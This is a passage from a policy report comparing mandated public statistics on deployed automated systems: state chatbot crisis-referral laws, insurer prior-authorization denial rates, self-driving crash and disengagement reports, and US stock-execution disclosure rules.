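Readers can't tell from the published figure alone that App A misses 2,000 people in distress while B and C each miss 42,000. They also can't tell that App C has three times A's share of distressed users, perhaps because it attracts lonely people or makes them worse.

A year-to-year change would be as ambiguous as a change in a raw incident count, and a fall might only mean that an update had broken the app's detector. False alarms also raise the count, so an app that displays the hotline number whenever someone types "this homework is killing me" will report more referrals than one that takes context into account.

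Publishing the number of users, which SB 243 does not require, would distinguish App B from the other two. To distinguish A from C, someone would have to check a random sample of conversations for people the app missed, and the law does not require that either.

### Oregon, Washington, Hawaii and Colorado

In *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, counted twelve states with companion-chatbot laws by mid-2026. Hawaii added another in July. All twelve require companies to refer suicidal users to crisis services. California and at least four other states also require some kind of regular reporting on how those safeguards work.

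The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires each operator to post its own report on a public website by December 31 every year, with the number of referrals it made during the previous calendar year. A referral made in January 2027 therefore need not appear in a published total until December 2028. The People-First model bill would require monthly postings.

Washington's HB 2225 also requires operators to publish the previous year's referral count on their websites and in their apps. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, says California and Oregon go further than Washington because they require a formal report, but all three states require the same count. The Oregon and Washington laws take effect on January 1, 2027. Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* notes that it is unclear whether companies must count referrals they made before then,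 and Oregon's text is also unclear on this.

One company could honestly publish different totals in different states. Washington counts eating disorders as self-harm, so an app that refers a user with anorexia to a crisis line may have to count that referral in Washington but not in Oregon. The laws also cover different products. Gluck observes that the California and Washington definitions depend on what a system is capable of, and so may cover general-purpose assistants. Oregon's definition covers only systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a personal dialogue. Neither California's nor Oregon's law specifies whether a company should count referrals only for users in that state or for users everywhere.

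Starting January 1, 2028, the Hawaii State Legislature's *S.B. No. 3001* (2026) requires the same annual count to be reported to the state health department.

Colorado could end up with better figures. The Colorado Attorney General describes a new annual report that must include "any additional metrics necessary to determine the efficacy and reliability" of a company's safeguards. The law leaves the choice of those metrics to the attorney general and gives no further detail. Companies start reporting on July 1, 2027, according to the Colorado General Assembly, and BillTrack50 (2026), a legislative database, says that the attorney general's office will post the data publicly. The wording would allow the office to ask what share of suicidal users each chatbot missed, but the office could equally ask for very little.

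### California's attempts to get the lost figures back

In 2026 California legislators tried to restore some of what they had cut. Assembly Member Gail Pellerin's AB 1988 would have made chatbots pause after a user's second message within 72 hours expressing an intent to harm themselves or someone else, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). The pause would have lasted until a human moderator had read the conversation and decided what to do.

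From January 1, 2028, the bill would also have required operators to report every crisis expression they detected, the length of each pause and how they responded. This would have restored the count of detections. The bill would also have partly standardized what counted as a crisis expression by requiring operators to judge messages in context, not just by keywords. But it did not require the state to publish the reports.

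The Assembly passed AB 1988 in May. The Senate's privacy committee then scheduled three hearings in June and canceled each one at Pellerin's request, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026). The bill had not advanced any further as of early July.

SB 1119, called Adam's Law, brought the audits back in a narrower form when it became law on September 10, 2026. Each company's protections for children must be independently audited by January 1, 2029, and every two years after that. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires companies to post a high-level summary of the results but keeps any full report they give the attorney general confidential. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.

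Earlier versions of this bill also required the attorney general to publish an annual report on all the audits, which could have allowed comparisons between companies, according to the successive digests collected by CalMatters (2026). The final law leaves each company to summarize its own audit. The auditor mostly checks whether a company has suitable policies and follows them, so a summary could be entirely favorable without including any figure on how often the chatbot fails. SB 1119 does not change the referral count in SB 243.

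### Incident reports that mostly stay with governments

The best-known AI laws require companies to report serious incidents to officials, but give the public much less information. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to report serious incidents to national authorities, usually within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. A deployer that discovers such an incident must inform the provider and the authorities. These duties were set to begin in August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone the high-risk rules, to December 2027 for uses such as hiring. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office since August 2025. Neither set of rules requires anyone to publish the number of incidents for each company.

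California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Starting in 2027, the office must produce an annual report that combines the incidents without naming the companies. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will issue annual reports.

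A government can act on a report like this within days, which it couldn't do with an annual statistic. But these reports would make poor public statistics. The SB 53 incidents are catastrophic or close to it, so the total should be around zero in most years, and publishing a total without names wouldn't put pressure on any one company.

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring a public error rate. It requires online platforms, except small ones, to publish reports on how they moderate content, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of any moderation software they use. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months and break down the accuracy figures by language. The breakdown is useful because a filter that works well in English may work badly in Maltese. The European Commission also set a common template, which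 platforms first used in full for reports published in early 2026.

The template standardizes where platforms report their accuracy figure more than how they calculate it. One platform might check a random sample of removed posts, while another might count successful appeals against removals, which misses every mistake that nobody contests. The figures also cover only software that moderates users' posts, so a company doesn't have to include bad medical advice given by its chatbot.

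### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or screens job applicants. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias within the year before use, and must publish a summary of the results. The central figure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the software passes 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 can still comply.

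An impact ratio doesn't measure whether the software picks good candidates, and it isn't always based on the employer's own applicants. The city's rules sometimes let an auditor use data pooled from several employers, or test data when there isn't enough historical data.

Few employers publish an audit summary. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit summaries and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give applicants. The title refers to a difficulty in interpreting those numbers. The law applies only where software substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and each employer decides for itself whether its software does. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer with no summary on its website is breaking the law, uses no such software, or has concluded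 that its recruiters still make the decisions.

The city's enforcement did little to clear this up. The New York State Comptroller's office, which audits city agencies, reported in December 2025 that the department in charge had received two complaints about such tools in about two years. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one that failed to comply, but the state auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

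A system that relies on complaints was unlikely to work here, because applicants rejected by software usually don't know that software rejected them. The law therefore provides little evidence on whether publishing impact ratios makes hiring fairer, because too few employers have published them.

### Insurers' decisions on whether to approve care

American health insurers often require a doctor to get approval before giving a treatment, and the patient may have to wait while the insurer decides whether it is necessary. This process is called prior authorization. In 2024 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the main public health insurance programs, ordered many insurers to publish figures on how they handle these requests. The first figures, for 2025, were due by March 31, 2026.

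The rule covers Medicare Advantage plans, which are private insurance for people in Medicare, most of them over 65. It also covers Medicaid managed care plans, which serve people with low incomes, and Marketplace plans, which people buy for themselves on HealthCare.gov. Each insurer must publish the percentages of requests it approved and denied, the percentage it approved after an appeal, and how long it took to decide. It must report urgent ("expedited") requests separately from standard ones. The rule does not cover prescription drugs.

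In August, the health policy organization KFF published an analysis of 14 large insurers' figures. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives these averages:

| | Standard requests denied | Expedited requests denied | Appealed standard denials overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 10% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 12% | 47% |
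| Marketplace plans | 18% | 16% | 43% |

Denial rates varied widely between companies. In Medicare Advantage, Elevance denied 5 percent of standard requests and UnitedHealth denied 17 percent. Among Marketplace insurers, the rate ranged from 3 percent at GuideWell to 25 percent at Centene. The typical decision on a standard request took about a day, although the law allowed two weeks.

These figures cover the combined work of people and software. KFF thinks the quick decisions partly reflect insurers' growing use of AI and electronic systems. But insurers don't have to report which requests a program decided and which a nurse or doctor decided, so nobody can separate the two or work out an error rate for AI from these figures. A bill before Congress would make Medicare Advantage plans report how many requests they approved or denied with the help of technology such as AI.

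### Whether an overturned denial was a mistake

A denial rate, like any refusal rate, counts both justified and mistaken refusals. The share of appeals that succeed doesn't show how many of all denials were mistaken, because it covers only the denials that patients appeal. If insurers reverse two-thirds of appealed Medicare Advantage denials, the share of all their denials that are wrong may still be higher or lower.

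The share of appeals that succeed doesn't show how many denials were wrong, because patients rarely appeal. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests, patients appeal 100 of the denials, and the insurer reverses 67. It has reversed 6.7 percent of its denials. The 900 denials that nobody appealed may all have been correct, or many may have been wrong and the patients too ill or too busy to fight them. People are presumably more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so 67 percent would overestimate the share of all denials that were wrong, but the figures don't show by how much.

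A reversal doesn't always mean that the insurer made an error either. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor later supplied. Overturn rates may also differ between markets because of their appeals rules. When a Medicare Advantage plan upholds a denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two markets. The inspector general of the federal health department has suggested that this encourages the plans to look harder at the first appeal. If so, Medicare Advantage's overturn rate, the highest of the three, partly reflects a better appeals process, and it would be wrong to rank that market worst because of it.

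Wrongly approved requests don't appear in the figures at all. A patient whose insurer approves a useless scan has no reason to appeal.

### What the missing counts hide

Insurers have to publish percentages but not the numbers behind them. For example, an insurer with 100,000 members might require approval for many treatments, receive 200,000 requests and deny 5 percent. Another insurer of the same size might require approval for few treatments, receive 50,000 requests and deny 20 percent. The published percentages would make the first insurer look four times better, even though both issued 10,000 denials, the same number per member, and the first insurer's members and doctors went through four times as much paperwork.

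In earlier work on Medicare Advantage, KFF found that insurers with more requests per member denied a smaller share of them, so the number of denials per member was similar across insurers with quite different denial rates.

The missing counts also affect the averages. KFF weighted each insurer's rate by its number of members. For the two insurers in the example, this gives an average denial rate of 12.5 percent, but together they denied 20,000 of 250,000 requests, or 8 percent. The 12 percent for Medicare Advantage is therefore not quite the share of requests that insurers denied, and nobody can calculate that share without the counts.

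This may help explain a discrepancy between two KFF publications. KFF's *Insurers’ Prior Authorization Data Offers Little Insight Into What Gets Approved* (2026), published in April, says that UnitedHealthcare reported approving 95 percent of requests in Medicare Advantage. The August analysis puts UnitedHealth's denial rate for standard requests in the same market at 17 percent. The April figure came from the company's website, while the August figure is an average across many contracts, weighted by membership. Weighting could account for part of the gap, but KFF doesn't explain the difference.

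Even a zero can be ambiguous. An insurer that reports approving 0 percent of appeals may have rejected every one or received none.

### A template that insurers could ignore

CMS had anticipated some of these problems. Its *Prior Authorization Metrics Reporting* offers insurers a form with columns for the number of times an outcome occurred, the total number of requests, and the percentage. In the sample data, an insurer denies 10,000 of 50,000 standard requests, and 3,000 of 5,000 appeals succeed. Anyone could compare insurers if they all used this form, but CMS only recommended the form and the counts, and most insurers used their own formats.

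Some insurers gave response times in hours and others in days. Some Marketplace insurers published a single national figure, while others published one for each state. A national figure is little help to a shopper who wants to know about plans in Ohio. L.A. Care, a Medicaid insurer, calculated its appeal figure differently from the other insurers, so KFF had to leave it out. KFF couldn't find any Marketplace figures for CVS, which had 5 percent of the market.

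CMS said it wanted consumers to use the figures when choosing a plan. Few probably will, since even a research organization that searched for the reports couldn't find all of them.

CMS has since tried to tighten the rules. In April 2026 it proposed making insurers report the number of requests as well as the percentage. They would also have to report how many requests they still denied after an appeal, and publish separate figures for drugs, starting in 2028 with data for 2027. According to KFF, the proposal would also specify the denominator for each percentage. In July CMS revised the template for the next reports to say that counts are "expected", though still not required, and that a page nobody can reach by ordinary browsing doesn't qualify as public.

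Neither change would require insurers to break the figures down by type of treatment. An insurer that approves nearly all scans but denies half of all requests for home nursing could still publish only a high overall approval rate.

### How exempting reliable doctors raises the denial rate

Some insurers run "gold card" programs, which exempt a doctor from prior authorization if the insurer has approved nearly all of that doctor's past requests. These programs spare good doctors and their patients a pointless wait, which most people would consider an improvement, but they make the published figures worse by removing requests that would probably have been approved.

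Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 requests a year. It denies 2 percent of the 6,000 from reliable doctors, or 120, and 20 percent of the 4,000 from other doctors, or 800, for an overall denial rate of 9.2 percent. If it then exempts the reliable doctors from sending requests, it still denies 800 of the remaining 4,000. Its denial rate more than doubles, to 20 percent, which makes it look harsher even though it refuses care to fewer patients.

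Conversely, an insurer can lower its denial rate by requiring approval for thousands of routine treatments that it always approves. KFF points out that a high approval rate may simply mean that an insurer requires permission for many things it almost never refuses. Comparing insurers' rates can therefore be misleading even if no insurer intends it.

If insurers published rates for each kind of treatment, a regulator could adjust for case mix by comparing their decisions on the same kinds of request. The adjustment would still leave out the requests that doctors no longer have to make. The number of denials per 1,000 members would account for those, and in the example it falls when the insurer introduces the gold card.

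### What one year of figures can't show about conduct

The 2025 figures cover decisions insurers made before anyone had seen the comparison, so they can show that Centene denied more Marketplace requests than GuideWell, but not whether publication changed how either company behaves. They are also an imperfect baseline, because insurers had known since 2024 that they would have to publish, and some may have changed their practices in advance.

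A second year of figures won't be enough to show whether disclosure changes conduct. In June 2025 a group of insurers promised to approve more requests in real time by 2027. In January 2026 the deadline for standard decisions in Medicare Advantage and Medicaid managed care fell from 14 days to 7. If response times improve in the 2026 figures, the promise or the new deadline could be the reason. Denial rates could fall because more insurers have adopted AI or because doctors have become better at filling in the forms.

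The usual remedy is a difference-in-differences study, which compares the change over time in a group under a rule with the change in a group not under it. States that run their own insurance marketplaces could be the comparison group here, because the federal rule doesn't apply to them. But the rule therefore doesn't make insurers in those states publish anything, so researchers would need another source for their denial rates. Medicare Advantage is easier to study over time, because its insurers have reported denials and appeals to the government for years, and researchers have the data for 2019 to 2024. KFF found that Medicare Advantage denial rates in 2025 were similar to those in its earlier analysis. This suggests that the prospect of posting the figures on company websites had little effect, though the evidence is weak because so much of the information was already available.

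The most concrete change so far came in Massachusetts, which collected better data. In 2025 it required insurers in its private market to hand over prior-authorization records that included counts, covered drugs, and were broken down by type of treatment. It published an analysis in 2026 and then barred insurers from requiring prior authorization for a range of treatments, including physical therapy and radiology for cancer patients. For some of these treatments, the analysis had found many requests and high approval rates, so the reviews had been delaying care without stopping much of it.

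The state had said in advance that it would use the data to guide its rules, so the figures probably influenced the decision. They could do so without any patient comparing insurers, and Nicholas expected AI usage data to have an effect in the same way. The federal figures would have been little use to the state, because they combine physical therapy with every other treatment in a single percentage.

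## Crash and disengagement reports for self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have the longest mandatory public record of how a deployed AI system behaves. Since 2014 California has required companies that test them to report how often a human had to take over, and since 2021 the federal government has collected and published reports of their crashes. As Santoro noted, these events can readily be measured per mile driven. But California abandoned its main statistic in 2026, and the federal crash reports don't include the miles each fleet drove.

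### What counted as a disengagement

The California Code of Regulations' old rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, defined a disengagement as switching off the autonomous mode because the technology had detected a failure or because safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. A disengagement was roughly like a chatbot's escalation to a human. Each year companies told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) what had caused each disengagement and whether the software, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated it. They also reported how many miles each car had driven autonomously, so anyone could calculate the miles per disengagement.

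The second reason left a lot to the company's judgment. A test driver who grabs the wheel when a cyclist wobbles may have prevented a crash or may just have been nervous. The company could replay the moment in a simulator, conclude that the car would have avoided a crash on its own, and decide that safety had not required the takeover.

Apple's report for 2018 shows how much disengagement rates depend on what a company counts. Over the whole period, Apple averaged about one disengagement per mile, a figure that Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* (2019) called ridiculous. But in July 2018 Apple had started counting only what it called important disengagements, and by that count its cars went about 2,000 miles between them. Robohub attributed the odd figures to different teams reporting different things.

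### Why the figures were not comparable

The Robot Report used the disengagement reports for 2020 to rank companies, putting Waymo first with 29,945 miles per disengagement, Cruise second with 28,520 and the Chinese company AutoX third with 20,367. Claims Journal (2020) called the reports a selective snapshot, but also the only standardized measure of the technology available to the American public. The California DMV warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

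One reason is the choice of route. Suppose a car needs a takeover every 10,000 miles in quiet suburbs and every 1,000 miles downtown. With identical software, a company that does 90 percent of its testing in the suburbs will report about 5,300 miles per disengagement, and one that splits its testing evenly between the two will report about 1,800, even though the second company is probably learning more.

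A company's disengagement rate also depends on the purpose of its testing and its instructions to drivers. Engineers who send a new version of the software to the junctions where the last one failed should expect more takeovers, as should a company that tells its test drivers to intervene at the first sign of trouble. A company could lower its rate by telling drivers to wait a little longer, but that would make the testing more dangerous.

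Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, used the figures for 2025 to criticize the robotaxi developer Nuro, whose average fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement to 646 in a year. The averages don't show whether Nuro's software became worse or the company moved to harder tests.

DEKRA's *Many causes for disengagement from highly automated driving* describes a study of the 2014–2019 reports, which found that disengagements started by the software became rarer as companies gained experience, while those started by drivers rose slightly. The researchers could not tell whether the drivers trusted the technology less or had learned where it was weak.

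The reports also left out the cars that most people would encounter. Companies did not have to report disengagements in commercial service, so the figures covered less of Waymo's driving as it moved from testing to carrying paying passengers. Driver-assistance software was also exempt. In *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles*, Goytia (2026) reports that Tesla again logged no autonomous test miles in California in 2025. Tesla ran what it called a robotaxi service in the San Francisco Bay Area, but according to CBT News, human drivers operated the cars with help from Tesla's software. A company that keeps a human responsible for the driving therefore does not have to report disengagements to the state, however much of the driving the software does.

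### What California counts now

On April 28, 2026, California adopted new rules that abolish disengagement reports. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) calls the rules the most comprehensive in the country. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the industry collectively opposed expanding the reports and argued that many disengagements were routine or precautionary. The department agreed that other measures were more closely connected to safety.

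Four kinds of monthly report replace them, and the duty to file began in late August:

- **System failures.** A company testing with a driver on board reports each time the driver took over because a malfunction kept the system from doing its part of the driving.
- **Immobilizations.** A company testing without a driver reports each time a car got stuck, for how long, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks.
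- **Hard braking.** Companies report each time a car braked harder than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second and lost at least 3 meters per second of speed, on a road with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more.
- **Miles driven.** Companies report autonomous miles for each car.

The new text closes the simulator loophole by requiring companies to report every system failure that led to a takeover, regardless of what a simulation predicts would have happened without the takeover. Companies still have to judge whether a malfunction caused the takeover, so the new count also depends partly on their opinion. But there is much less room to dispute whether a car got stuck than whether a driver took over because they were nervous.

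The braking rule is more precise, but it leaves a large gap because it covers only faster roads. A robotaxi that repeatedly brakes hard on residential streets with a 25-mile-per-hour limit will generate no reports under this rule. The department excluded slower roads because unexpected braking is less likely to cause a collision there, and because it worried that reports of harmless stops would mislead the public.

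The rules require companies to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. SFMTA, San Francisco's transportation agency, had also asked for monthly data on how often companies do this, but the adopted reporting rules for testing don't require that data.

The public may also see less than before, because the testing rules don't require the DMV to publish the reports companies send it. They provide only that a redacted version "may be subject to disclosure" under the state's public records law. The old rule didn't require publication either, but the DMV posted the disengagement reports every year. If it posts the new reports too, readers will get better figures more often.

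### The federal crash reports

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for road safety, issued its Standing General Order in June 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies to the car makers, software developers and fleet operators named on an attached list. They must report a crash on a public road if the car's driving automation was engaged at any point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. A car can count as involved in a crash without touching anything, for example if someone alleges that its sudden braking made two other cars collide.

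Reporting duties differ between automated driving systems, which can do all the driving in at least some conditions, and driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's, which can steer and brake but need a driver's full attention.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to the hospital, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
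| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | Within 5 days | No report |
| Only damage, probably over $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Only damage, probably $1,000 or less | By the 15th of the next month, if the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved | No report |

The five-day deadline starts when the company receives notice of the crash, and an unverified news story or customer complaint counts as notice. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully can be penalized up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

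NHTSA publishes most of each report, but companies may ask it to withhold three fields: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. In *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Consumer Reports objects that outsiders often need the narrative to understand how a crash occurred. In 2025 Waymo generally let the public read its narratives, while Tesla withheld them for its robotaxis in Austin. The other fields can still help outsiders judge the software. For example, Walford (2026) describes in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* a Tesla filing classified as a remote operator collision.

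The 2025 amendment relaxed the order. Before it, companies had to file a first report on serious crashes within one day, there was no $1,000 threshold, and a tow-away alone required a report for a driver-assistance system. Some people had expected the administration to repeal the order entirely, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. The agency's chief counsel, quoted in FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025), said the aim was to let companies "develop faster and spend less time on unnecessary process". A fall in reported crashes after June 2025 may reflect only the new thresholds.

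The counts are also a poor way to compare companies. A company whose cars automatically send it data will learn of crashes that another company would miss, so better monitoring can make a company look worse. NHTSA also warns that several companies may report the same crash.

### False and late reports

The most serious enforcement case began in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging.

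Cruise had the video and said it had played the full recording for state officials the next day. A review by outside lawyers later found that connection problems had interfered with the playback and that Cruise's staff had not pointed out the dragging. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing safety and misrepresentation. According to the California State Assembly, Cruise lost its permits for commercial service and for testing without a human operator.

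The later fines were small for a company of Cruise's size. California's utilities commission, which regulates robotaxi services, fined Cruise $112,500 in June 2024. In September, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and accept closer reporting requirements. In November, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December.

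Losing permission to operate clearly hurt Cruise much more than the $2.1 million in penalties. Readers of the 2020 table, where Cruise ranked just behind Waymo, could not have foreseen any of this. Companies produce their own figures, so a company can look excellent until someone checks one of those figures against a video.

In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit query into Tesla because the company had submitted many crash reports several months after the crashes, although the reporting order required them within days. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. An audit query examines whether a company complied and carries no penalty in itself. Late reports make the figures published in the meantime too low, and readers can't tell by how much.

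### Comparing crash rates with human drivers

Most studies of crashes per mile concern Waymo, and Waymo's employees wrote the best-known ones. Kusano and colleagues studied 7.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver. They compared the crashes Waymo had reported under the federal order with human crash rates, adjusted for vehicle type, road type, and unreported crashes. Waymo's cars were in 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes per mile and 80 percent fewer crashes with a reported injury. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes a 2025 sequel that covered 56.7 million miles and split crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

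Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police reports. Di Lillo and colleagues, a team from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, studied 25.3 million miles in four cities. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that they found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than expected from human drivers. Compared with people driving only the newest cars, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent, so the age of other people's cars explains little of the gap. The injury figure rests on two claims where the team expected 26, but one more claim would have lowered the reduction only to 88 percent.

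Chen and Shladover, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, did an independent comparison of crash rates in San Francisco. Driverless Waymo cars crashed less often per mile than Uber's human drivers, and driverless Cruise cars crashed more often. There were too few injuries to rank the companies by injury rate. Supporters of mandatory statistics hope for comparisons like this. It showed a difference between Waymo and Cruise, which had looked similar in disengagement reports, and it was possible because California required both companies to report their mileage.

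Most of the disputes are about the crash rate for human drivers. Robotaxi companies must report minor bumps, while NHTSA has estimated that police don't learn of roughly a third of injury crashes and more than half of crashes that cause only property damage. The human rate therefore needs some correction, and the size of that correction affects the result. Suppose police record 4 injury crashes per million miles of human driving and a robotaxi fleet has 3, so the fleet looks 25 percent safer. If police miss a third of the human crashes, the true human rate is 6 and the fleet is 50 percent safer.

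For years Waymo's passenger service stayed off freeways and within mapped parts of a few warm cities, so a national average is the wrong baseline for its crash rate. The studies try to match the areas and road types but can't match everything. The human baseline also includes drunk and exhausted drivers. Including them is fair if the question is whether robotaxis reduce harm on the roads as they are, but beating that average doesn't prove that the software drives better than a sober, attentive person.

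Empty cars also complicate comparisons of injury rates with human drivers. According to the California State Assembly, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers. An empty car has no occupants to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least one. This difference alone may explain some of the reduction in injuries per mile, but it can't explain the reduction in property claims.

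Even so, the reductions are large, and they appear in both the claims data and the crash reports. Deaths are much harder to compare because they are so rare. US roads see somewhat more than one death per 100 million miles, so even 200 million miles of ordinary driving would result in only two or three.

### Which companies publish their miles

The federal order doesn't require companies to report how far their fleets drove. The California State Assembly counted 927 crashes in 12 months of reports, but those reports lack the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

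Waymo publishes that mileage voluntarily. It reported 170.7 million miles without a human driver through December 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026. By early 2026, Tesla had given investors occasional running totals for its robotaxis, but no comparable breakdown by city. Other operators mostly announce round-number milestones. Unraveling seems to have started when the company with the best record published, then stopped because the others felt too little pressure to follow.

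Researchers have tried to work around the gap in mileage data. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided recorded incidents by autonomous miles in California and got 1.67 per million miles. It cautions that some of the incidents happened in other states, whose miles are missing from the denominator. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids mileage by comparing the mix of crash types among driverless cars with the mix among human drivers. If intersection crashes make up a smaller share for driverless cars, the intersection crash rate has fallen by more than the overall rate. The comparison helps engineers find weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how often the cars crash, since a fleet that had every type of crash twice as often would have the same mix.

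### Whether reporting changed the driving

Some changes came soon after reported crashes. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, which was running cars in Dallas and Austin with safety monitors in the driver's seat. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* says the agency had identified 16 crashes, including some in which the cars changed lanes into other vehicles. In August Avride recalled 223 vehicles to install new software. The federal order requires companies to report such crashes, so the reports very probably helped NHTSA see the pattern. Avride said its incidents had been declining relative to its mileage, and it may already have been working on the problem.

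An earlier Waymo recall shows that a recall date can mislead about when a problem was fixed. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 after Waymo cars hit gates, chains and other objects. Waymo updated the software in late 2024 and recalled about 1,200 vehicles the following May, so the recall mostly recorded a repair already made. The investigation may have sped up that repair.

In both cases the reports could have worked just as well if NHTSA had kept them secret, because investigators could have acted on them without customers seeing them. The Cruise suspension is even weaker evidence that publication changes conduct, since officials acted on what they learned about one crash and about the company's honesty. It does show that a reporting duty lets regulators punish a company for hiding the facts.

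Crash reports also miss dangerous behavior that doesn't cause a crash. In 2025 Waymo cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses, which is illegal because children may be crossing. These were not crashes, so the order did not require Waymo to report them. A news video and complaints from Austin's school district, which has cameras on its buses, revealed the problem. Waymo recalled its software that December, but the incidents continued. In November 2026 federal regulators were investigating whether the fix had worked, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). California's new notices of noncompliance, which police can issue when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, might reveal such a problem sooner.

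The long-run improvement is the hardest change to attribute to disclosure. Waymo's miles per disengagement rose from about 5,600 in 2017 to nearly 30,000 in 2020. Some of that may reflect easier routes or different counting, but the cars surely improved. Waymo would have wanted them to improve even without the reports, because a robotaxi business isn't viable if the cars keep needing a human. Its engineers also had far more detailed logs than the reports it sent to the state.

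No study appears to isolate the effect of publishing these figures on how the cars drive. The federal order applied to the whole industry at once, leaving no comparable companies outside it. The 2025 amendment relaxed the rules more for driver-assistance systems than for automated driving, and a difference-in-differences study could compare the two. But the amendment also stopped the collection of the crash reports that such a study would count, so researchers would need another measure that continued unchanged, such as insurance claims. For claims to work, insurers would have to know whether the software was engaged when each crash happened.

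## Stock-execution reports and whether customers act on them

Economists have come closer to isolating the effect of publication in studies of American stock trading. Since 2001, firms that carry out trades have had to publish monthly figures on how good a price they give. Comparable statistics should be especially likely to change behavior in this market because most readers are professionals, price quality can be measured in cents, and a reader who dislikes a firm's figures can send the next order elsewhere.

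### What a trade costs

When someone taps "buy" in a trading app, their broker usually sends the order to a trading venue, such as the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) or a firm that sells customers shares it owns. Venues differ in price and speed, and the customer seldom knows which one handled the order.

The standard measure of price is the effective spread. Suppose the best public offer to buy a stock is $20.00 and the best offer to sell is $20.08, so the midpoint is $20.04. A customer who buys at $20.06 pays 2 cents more than the midpoint. The effective spread is twice that, 4 cents, which is half the 8-cent gap between the public quotes. The margin is doubled because the customer will probably pay a similar one again when selling.

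This customer paid $10 more than the midpoint price for 500 shares. A venue that sold at $20.05 would have charged only $5 above the midpoint. But the customer sees only the price paid, so they cannot know what another venue would have charged.

### The American rules of 2000

In November 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of stock markets, adopted two rules. The first, now called Rule 605, requires each trading venue to publish a monthly electronic report in a fixed format. The report gives the venue's effective spreads, its execution speed, the share of orders it filled and how often it beat the public quotes, broken down by stock, five order types and four order sizes.

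The second, now Rule 606, requires brokers to disclose every quarter where they send their customers' orders and whether those venues pay them for the business. With both reports, a customer could discover that a broker sends most of its orders to a venue with poor prices.

The SEC's *Disclosure of Order Execution and Routing Practices*, which announced the rules, describes the shortcomings of voluntary disclosure. Some venues gave figures to consultants, who sold their analyses to brokers. Others refused, and brokers could not always compare the figures they received. The agency's staff estimated that investors in Nasdaq stocks would save $110 million a year on simple orders if venues with worse-than-median spreads improved to the median.

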